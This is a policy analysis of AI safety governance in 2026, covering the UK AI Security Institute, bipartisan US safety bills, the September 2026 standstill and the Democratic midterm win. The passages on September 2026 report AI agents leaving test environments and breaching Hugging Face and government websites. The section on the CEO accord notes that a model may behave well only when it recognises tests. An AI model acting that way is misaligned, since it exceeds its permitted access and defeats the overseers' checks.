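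Some of this goodwill probably depends on the institute's lack of power. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether it would receive statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In a Commons debate, Labour's Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images (transcribed in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). She was arguing for stronger controls on companies, and such a proposal would divide people who agree about the research budget.

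The second explanation people give is that a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, which approves its spending plans almost automatically. The Treasury could therefore settle four years of funding in one document, whereas Congress still has not settled the American centre's funding for a single year. But a majority makes it just as easy to cut funding, so it does not explain why Labour wanted to fund the institute. In August 2024, Labour shelved an £800 million supercomputer that the Conservatives had promised to Edinburgh, before reviving the plan a year later.

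The institute's links to the prime minister explain its influence in 2026 better than its survival in 2024. According to Transformer, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair. The institute got its £120 million less than a month later. This suggests that its funding did not depend on her holding those jobs, though officials had probably settled much of the budget before she gave them up.

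Technical skill helped as well. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that developers gave the institute early access to their models because they respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Respect was only part of the reason, because the leading companies had already promised access in 2023 at the request of Sunak, then prime minister, before the institute existed. The institute's good work presumably made them willing to continue. The American centre also has some of the best technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, but the White House still removed its director.

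The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the large increase of October 2026 with growing alarm about security incidents, including an OpenAI model's breach of an Australian government health website. That alarm is a simpler explanation than the 2024 election, which explains the timing poorly because Labour had already been in power for over two years. Governments and companies also shut down websites over newly discovered PHP flaws two days before the increase, but that was too late to have shaped the plan. techUK put the whole AI security package at more than £415 million, and a new biosecurity programme got more than the institute did.

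### A second change, within the same party

Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first day. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that a Lords minister confirmed the institute would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for about three generations of leading AI models. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* quotes similar criticism from business and reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

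DSIT was only three years old and had problems. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (James Ball, 2026), a former programme director at the Institute for Government lists low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to American technology companies. Given these problems, moving the institute away from DSIT may turn out well.

So far Burnham has used the institute more publicly than Trump has used the American centre. At the end of November he cited its advice when he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. He asked the institute to publish a letter about the risks it had briefed him on, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The American centre has meanwhile moved closer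 to the White House and stopped publishing. Being close to a national leader can therefore make testers more or less visible, depending on what the leader wants. No law would prevent a later prime minister from silencing the British institute.

Britain may also have less to lose by being open about test results. Most leading models come from American companies, so a bad result is less likely to hurt a British national champion, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

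### What the United States could copy

Transformer doubts that Washington could simply copy the British model, because the two governments work differently. The clearest example is that a British government with a parliamentary majority can pass its own spending plans, whereas neither American party can pass a spending bill through the Senate alone.

Congress could still copy the four-year budget. It gave Project BioShield ten years of funding in advance, and a much smaller sum could give the American centre or a grant programme similar security. Such a budget would not be guaranteed in either country, because Britain plans another spending review in 2027 and a later Congress can cancel money that agencies have not yet committed, as it did with part of BioShield's funding.

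The pooled fund would be easier still. NSF has already used Open Philanthropy's money, so an American programme could probably take money from several donors and coordinate with allied governments. It would need firmer rules than Britain has published on what a company may ask for in return, and it should announce a second round only once it has the money.

Links to the national leader are also easy to create, and the White House is already creating them. A reputation for skill takes longer to build because outsiders have to see the work. The American centre had begun to earn one with its reports on DeepSeek, and the White House could let it resume publishing without needing anything from Congress.

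Agreement between the parties is only partly within anyone's control. American politicians agree on much of this issue, and the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the American centre in law. In 2024 Labour inherited an institute that neither British party had used against the other, and ministers have kept it that way partly by leaving the argument over regulation to others.

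## Cross-party AI safety bills in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have worked together on AI safety since 2023. They have published a spending plan, written several joint bills and once voted together in the Senate, 99 to 1. But by the November 2026 election, Congress had not passed safety rules for the most advanced models or created a dedicated alignment research programme.

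### Schumer's forums and the $32 billion roadmap

In 2023 Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, formed a working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. They arranged three briefings for senators that summer and nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn, closed to the press. More than 150 experts took part. The first forum, on 13 September, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, along with union leaders, civil rights campaigners and a few researchers. One forum dealt with guarding against AI's risks, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

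In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the roadmap, which asked Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) explains that the commission put federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $1 billion in fiscal 2020 and proposed doubling it every year for five years. That would bring annual spending to about $32 billion.

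Congress had already capped ordinary spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, so Schumer wanted emergency appropriations, which do not count against the caps. He expected to ask for a similar amount for defence.

The roadmap reserved none of the $32 billion for safety. Its many priorities included chip research, regional technology hubs, new materials and help for local election offices. The AI Safety Institute, as the federal testing centre was then called, shared one item with overdue repairs to NIST's buildings. "Explainability" and security were among several research topics listed under trustworthy AI. A later chapter recommended that committees write legislation to advance research on the risks of capable AI systems. That research could well have covered alignment, but the chapter did not specify an amount or agency.

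Cooper (2024) reported in *Senate Lawmakers Request Funding to Support NIST’s AI Safety Consortium* that senators had asked the Appropriations Committee for only $10 million to establish the institute, about 0.03 per cent of $32 billion.

Congress never came close to the larger figure. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, counted $3.12 billion of non-defence spending on AI research in fiscal 2023 and $2.98 billion in fiscal 2024. The 2025 budget was the first that could have reflected the roadmap. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) reports spending on a narrower category, research that is mainly about AI. Outside the Pentagon, agencies' spending in this category rose from $1.56 billion in 2024 to an estimated $1.60 billion in 2025. The Trump administration then requested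 $1.25 billion for 2026.

The spending caps and the size of the request explain the roadmap's failure better than the 2024 election does. A plan to multiply a budget by ten gives appropriators an easy reason to refuse, and this one had so many beneficiaries that a senator who cared about safety could not tell how much of the money would go to it. Republicans won the Senate that November, but Schumer could schedule votes there until January 2025, more than seven months after he published the plan. Republicans already controlled the House, so he needed their agreement even before the election.

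### Ninety-nine votes for leaving state laws alone

Congress came closest to complete agreement on AI over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The bill was going through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but requires provisions to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban for the Senate so that states would have to suspend many of their AI laws to get a share of a $500 million fund.

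Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and protected some state laws on children's safety and on copying people's voices and likenesses. She then withdrew her support and proposed removing the whole provision. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against.

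The 99 senators who voted to remove the ban had different reasons. Blackburn worried about Tennessee's musicians and about children online, and she was willing to override state laws once Congress had passed its own protections. Josh Hawley of Missouri distrusted the technology companies. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought states should be free to experiment, and 17 Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the ban. Democrats such as Maria Cantwell of Washington wanted states to be able to keep protecting consumers, since Congress had not acted. Cruz voted to remove his own provision because it was certain to lose by then.

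This vote is very weak evidence of support for research money. The coalition held together for one night because all its members could get what they wanted by deleting the same paragraph. Removing the ban required no spending and created no programme. Senators who object to federal interference in state law may object just as strongly to a new federal grant programme, and those who want strict rules may support grants but consider them a poor substitute.

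It did not settle the argument over pre-emption either. In September 2026, Cruz was still calling for federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and the dispute complicated most of that year's larger bills.

### Polls by party

Many voters in both parties were worried about AI before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025 Pew asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fifty per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited.

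That spring, Gallup asked people whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules had the support of 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans. This is stronger evidence than answers to a question about feelings, because respondents were told that the rules might slow AI development. But the question combined AI safety with data security, and someone mainly worried about a stolen bank password would presumably have chosen the rules too.

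The parties differed more on whether they trusted the government to regulate AI. In another Pew survey in 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to do so effectively. A Republican was president at the time, and many of these answers may have reflected opinions of him.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll as showing that Americans overwhelmingly wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Results like this depend heavily on wording, since few people will defend a technology just described to them as dangerous. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude from such results that voters would welcome safety rules, but not that they would support research grants, because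 none of the questions was about paying for research.

### From a resignation to a standstill, September 2026

In June 2026, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that many Democrats would rather wait until after the coming election, when they might have more control over the final law. Some Republicans who disliked the technology companies, including Hawley, did not want to give the industry anything that looked like a victory. Cantwell answered "It's June" when Semafor asked her whether Congress could pass something that year.

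Then in July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. According to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had left test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations.

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to AP, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

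Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with much of the warning and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In a post reproduced in ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026), he added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which was a direct argument for alignment research.

The politicians who responded on 9 September mostly talked about rules. Cruz said on a television talk show that Coxon's posts were "highly concerning". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called them another reason to pass his bill requiring a "kill switch" to shut a model down. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it was past time for Congress to act.

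On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators were Cruz; John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By the next morning they were disagreeing about how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

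Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the senators' draft might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model, and the company could challenge the decision there. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

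By then, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also called for developers to pace the release of new models, and Altman and Musk had supported him. AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September.

President Trump replied on social media the same day, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and comparing it with the investigations and impeachments of his first term. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thune still told reporters that Congress could guard against the worst threats without losing the race with China.

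Activity in Congress peaked on Tuesday 15 September. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a vote on their testing bill. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, and some had already asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Sanders shared a stage with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. But Johnson said the companies could "self-police", and Thune no longer sounded sure that his bill would advance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

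The next day, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a narrower bill that required a kill switch but left the companies in control of it. He asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul argued the requirement might apply to search engines and software that checks drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

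The House then recessed until after the election, but the incidents continued. In the last full week of September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to get into an Australian government site. That weekend, it disclosed that the agents had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies. On Monday 28 September, it cancelled the release of its next model, Astra 6.1, after the model failed internal safety tests, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*.

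The next morning, Cruz and Klobuchar said their committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee work would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Later that day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to create an AI Safety Board with power to set binding standards. Cruz objected, saying the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said he wanted a role for independent judges and a solution to the patchwork of state laws.

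### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump had lunch with AI executives at the White House while Cruz and Warner were arguing. Six of the executives signed a one-page accord: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and a board committee should oversee everything. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord says that turning the steps into law may make sense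 over time.

The accord's mention of alignment is welcome, but researchers still have no dependable test for alignment. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests and that the board read the results, but would probably miss a model that behaves well only because it recognises the tests. The accord therefore makes better alignment research more valuable but provides no public money for it.

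On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers and religious groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became his AI "czar". The other leaders were Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its stated task is to keep America in the lead, and Hindustan Times's account mentions no budget for research. But Michael's office oversees DARPA, which runs AI Forge, so he already has some responsibility for alignment grants.

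Neither needed a vote, so the White House could create both within a week, and Trump or his successor could drop them just as quickly.

### The bills compared

The table covers the four main bills and the two that senators blocked in September. Roll Call and Solender (2026) describe most of them in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Research money | Status at the end of September 2026 |
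|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Republican and Democrat | The Energy Department would test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control | None reported | No floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | Republican and Democrat | Large developers would publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk; state laws on AI development would lapse for three years | None reported | No floor vote |
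| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | Democrat and Republican | Powerful models would need a kill switch; the Department of Homeland Security could order shutdowns | None reported | No floor vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar) | Independent and Democrat | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new regulator sets standards | None reported | No floor vote |
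| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Republican | Companies would build and control their own kill switches | None reported | Paul objected |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner–Schatz) | Democrats | A board would set binding standards, see models 45 days before release and receive incident reports | None reported | Cruz objected |

"None reported" means news coverage describes no research funding. The bills' provisions could still authorize some, and a testing programme at the Energy Department would certainly need staff and computers. But the sponsors did not present any of these bills as a way to fund research.

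The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to supporting alignment research. Its testers would study loss of control, and some of the methods they developed would help alignment researchers. Hawley described it as a firmer version of work the administration was already doing informally. The FRONTIER Act is the most comprehensive of the joint bills. Trahan liked that it would give responsibility to the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work, rather than to the security agencies. Its pre-emption clause put off several Democrats and safety advocates. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, addressed the testing centre's funding in a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act.

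Sponsors from both parties were not enough to advance a bill on the floor. Three of the four main bills had them, but got no further there than the fourth, which had no Republican sponsors.

### Why such a strong alarm produced no law

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was about as strong as it could be. The incidents were real, the warnings came from inside the companies, and even Cruz took them seriously. Something must have been missing from the other two streams, policy and politics.

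The policy stream contained many proposals, but most were not ready. Thune and Klobuchar had been working on AI legislation since the previous Congress but still had not released their new text in mid-September. Warner's bill did not yet have a number when he asked the Senate to pass it. The proposals also had different aims. Sanders wanted to stop development, Kennedy wanted companies to hold the switch, and Lieu wanted the government to have one too. After Sputnik, by contrast, Lister Hill's staff could take an education bill that the Senate had debated for years and rename it.

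The politics stream was worse, because Trump opposed new rules, Johnson would not schedule votes on them, and an ordinary bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Many Democrats expected a better deal in January. There was also little time, because the House left Washington less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut" by 16 September.

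Trump's "hoax" post does not fully explain the failure, although he probably could have stopped any bill with a veto. On 10 and 11 September, several days before he wrote it, the Senate negotiators were already disagreeing about how strong the rules should be. Their draft also had to deal with state laws, and both issues would have been difficult under a more sympathetic president too.

Critics of Kingdon's model would point out that it is easy to find a stream that wasn't ready once a bill has failed. Kennedy's attempt is a slightly better test, because his bill failed even though it was short and complete, came from a Republican and was gentle towards the companies. However, one senator can block a bill under unanimous consent, so the failure shows only that the leaders were unwilling to give up time for a vote, not how a vote would have gone.

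AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* notes that Congress has acted quickly in other crises, including the financial collapse of 2008 and the pandemic, when a Republican president had to work with Democrats. Solender lists three large bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Two were mainly spending laws, with $1.2 trillion for infrastructure and $280 billion for semiconductors and research. The third was the first major gun safety law in decades. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but they fit the common view that the parties agree more easily on spending than on rules.

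### Was a research bill ever on offer?

The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, a research bill with sponsors from both parties, would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, along with voluntary standards and testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems. It would have imposed few duties on companies. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. The roadmap also endorsed a series of prize-like "grand challenges" and the CREATE AI Act, which would have authorized a shared national pool of computing power for researchers.

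None of these bills was specifically about alignment, and they mainly offered the field a more secure testing centre. The grand challenges were meant to transform science, engineering and medicine with AI, or to improve the design of software and hardware. Alignment researchers could have used the shared computers, but so could anyone trying to make models more capable.

In September 2026, no prominent member of Congress proposed a bill solely to fund alignment research, even though the issue had a far larger audience by then. Paul's committee would have studied the danger through a few months of hearings and a report, but it would not have funded any experiments. Tillis called for "a kind of Manhattan Project", the phrase AE Studio had used for publicly funded research, but he wanted the industry to run the project and use it to work out how to regulate itself.

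A research bill would have avoided several of that month's obstacles. It would have needed no clause on state laws and no court decision on what counts as reasonable care. Trump objected to restrictions on American companies, and his own administration had started AI Forge and asked for more money for the testing centre. Congress also had to pass a stopgap spending law for the new fiscal year, and did so with large majorities. Stopgaps can contain exceptions for particular programmes, and $50 million for alignment grants would have been a very small one.

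There are good reasons to doubt it would have worked. Senators who wanted rules might have seen research as a way for Congress to appear to act, much as Kennedy saw Paul's committee. Republicans would have had to vote to study a danger that Trump had just called a hoax. Appropriators would have asked which programme should lose the money. A sum agreed in two weeks might have gone to whoever could write a proposal fastest, as some of the biodefence money did after 2001.

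These objections are less serious than a veto threat, and nobody tested them. Advocates of alignment research had Hubinger's public statement that the field had no plan for superintelligence, and they had both parties' attention for about a week. But they apparently had no draft bill that named an agency and a funding amount, and no senator willing to introduce one.

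## The Democratic Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173, as Commander (2026) reports in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*. Louisiana will settle the last two seats in run-off elections on 12 December. In the Senate, Democrats took nine Republican seats and will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, according to the Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Trump stays in office for two more years.

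### Did AI decide votes?

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The figure was 65 per cent among Democrats and 39 per cent among Republicans, according to MeriTalk. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Reason magazine concluded that *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

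Far fewer people named AI when polls asked them for a single issue. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22 per cent named the economy. They conclude that AI was a small but meaningful influence. The campaigns seem to have agreed, since Democrats spent more on advertisements about technology and AI than on advertisements about crime.

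Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. The exit poll also combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer. The poll is good evidence that AI was a common secondary worry, but it provides very little information about support for alignment research.

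### The campaign money

Two networks of political groups spent at least $117 million to influence AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter regulation and whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation and whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. At least 41 of its 48 candidates won.

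Leading the Future's win rate is higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the cryptocurrency industry using the same method to make its record look better. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million on a Republican senator who lost. Public First spent $15 million, almost a quarter of its total, on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary in June.

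Neither group had much to do with the Democratic landslide. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The results may still make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. They may matter less for research funding, because the two sides were fighting over regulation, and a donor who dislikes safety rules has no obvious reason to oppose grants to university laboratories.

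### One midterm election, so far

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, calling the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Exit polls suggest the causes were more ordinary, with CBS News finding that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump and that voters who thought the economy was bad chose Democrats. Young people, Latinos and women, among whom Trump had gained in 2024, moved back towards the Democrats. Just over half of voters still had an unfavourable opinion of the Democratic Party.

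Some of the new seats are very insecure. In southern Minnesota, Jake Johnson won by 317 votes out of about 325,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). Trump had carried the district by 12 points two years earlier. Yoon, in *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*, attributes the swing there to tariffs, diesel prices, immigration raids and the cost of living.

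Democrats won 257 House seats in 2008, almost as many as in 2026, and lost the chamber two years later. Key needed two decades of election returns to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, and 2026 is only one election. Anyone designing an alignment programme in 2027 should therefore assume that Republicans may control part of Congress again by 2029.

The 26-point gap between the parties in the NBC poll is another reason for caution. In 2025, Pew found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI. The two questions were too different for the results to show that the parties have moved apart, but a similar gap in 2028 would hurt a programme that needs votes from both.

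### What the new majorities can do without Trump

Committee chairs choose the subjects of hearings, demand documents, issue subpoenas and can ask Congress's auditor to investigate. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) predicts that new majorities will use these powers early. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review.

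The federal testing centre is a likely subject of oversight. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects questions about how changes of leadership and staff have affected the centre's independence. A committee could demand the model assessments that the centre has not published since June, or ask its former director to testify about his removal. This would give the public useful information, but the administration can fight a subpoena and keep classified results secret. In late November, Trump also told federal contractors to involve the White House when Congress asks about their work, according to a summary in Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

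Democrats can also approve bills in committee and pass them through the House without Republican votes. The table shows how many Republican votes they need at each step, assuming everyone votes and no Democrat defects. The count of 56 in the Senate includes independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Bernie Sanders.

| Step | Votes required | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing, subpoena or committee approval | a committee majority at most | 0 |
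| Passing a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | 0 (42 Democrats could vote no) |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 30 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

At least four Republican senators might help. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have sponsored AI safety bills, Todd Young worked on Schumer's roadmap, and Ted Cruz says he wants common ground on catastrophic risk. But it is hard to think of a strict AI law that all four would support along with every Democrat. If six Democrats objected to a bill, its sponsors would need ten Republicans.

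Overriding a veto is harder still, because it would need the votes of 11 Republican senators, a quarter of those who will be left. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

### Why money can move when rules cannot

Democrats and Trump have to negotiate about spending every year, because agencies run out of money and close if the two sides cannot agree on appropriations. A small research programme can become law as part of the deal. They are under no such pressure to agree on an AI safety law, because without one the government carries on under existing law.

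The 2026 science spending bill passed by large majorities, so there were already enough votes for such a deal before the election. The election mainly changed who writes the bills. From January, Democrats will chair the appropriations subcommittees, so they can put $100 million for alignment into the first draft, and Republicans would have to ask to remove it.

Trump also needs Democratic votes for his largest spending goal, $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027. His budget director, Russell Vought, has ruled out using reconciliation next year to pass it with Republican votes alone, as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports. An alignment programme would be a very cheap concession, but Democrats will have many other requests, most of them more popular.

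The other bill that Congress treats as compulsory is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and has passed every year for half a century. The act could order DARPA to run an alignment programme for ten years and set a spending ceiling, but it only authorizes spending, so the money would have to come from the separate defence appropriation. That appropriation is large enough to accommodate the programme. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,073 billion, and $100 million is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of that.

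Legislators already try to pass AI measures by adding them to the defence act. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. But a provision can be dropped even when the act itself passes, and a year earlier Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure. Alignment grants would have fewer opponents than chip controls but also fewer supporters, so negotiators looking for something to drop might not expect anyone to complain.

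### Where the two bills stand

Negotiators expected to release the final defence act within days of the agreement on chips. The AI measures that Eastland describes concern exports, not alignment research, and adding a new programme this late would be difficult.

Appropriations are much further behind. Current funding expires on 11 December, and Defense Daily reports that the House and Senate have not even agreed on total spending for 2027. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that the talks centre on another stopgap bill, which would last until late March. Democrats also want the bill to restrict offensive military operations against Iran.

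A stopgap until March would give alignment advocates an opportunity, because Democrats would be in charge when Congress finished the 2027 spending bills that the old Congress drafted. Democrats could add an alignment programme to those bills instead of waiting for fiscal 2028. However, the programme could not start under the stopgap, and by April only half the fiscal year would be left. Congress might also remove the opportunity by extending the stopgap for the whole year, as it did in 2025.

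The White House has asked for several exceptions in the next stopgap spending bill, including more money for munitions, a new battleship and missile defence. Alignment advocates would need somebody in the negotiations to ask for an exception for alignment research.

### Getting the administration to spend the money

Even after Trump signs an appropriation, his administration can delay or block the grants it funds. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that the administration appears to be withholding money at several science agencies, including NSF. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has denied that the White House is involved in NSF's grant decisions, but public records released since then have led some people to doubt him.

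Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who is likely to chair the House science committee, wants Congress to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent". For an alignment programme, that could mean providing "no less than" $100 million, setting a date for the call for proposals and requiring scientific reviewers to rank them. The testing centre has no guaranteed minimum because its funding is set at "up to" $10 million.

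Strict instructions also have a drawback. Alignment research changes quickly, so a list of topics that Congress writes in 2027 could be out of date by the time a doctoral student finishes a thesis on one of them. It would be safer for Congress to set the amount of funding and the deadlines and let scientists choose the topics.

### Who has mentioned research?

Few of the leading figures have said they want more research money. The table draws on FedScoop, National Law Review, MeriTalk, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

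| Person | Position in 2027 | Stated priorities | Research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer | Senate majority leader | comprehensive legislation on AI's risks to security, workers and consumers | No |
| Maria Cantwell | likely chair, Senate Commerce Committee | enforceable standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release, incident reports | No |
| Zoe Lofgren | likely chair, House science committee | reversing science cuts; laws on quantum technology, fusion and AI | **Yes**, but not alignment specifically |
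| Lori Trahan | House Democrat | a stronger FRONTIER Act; making developers liable for harm | No |
| John Hickenlooper | Senate Democrat | outside evaluation of models, national security, clear rules for companies | No |
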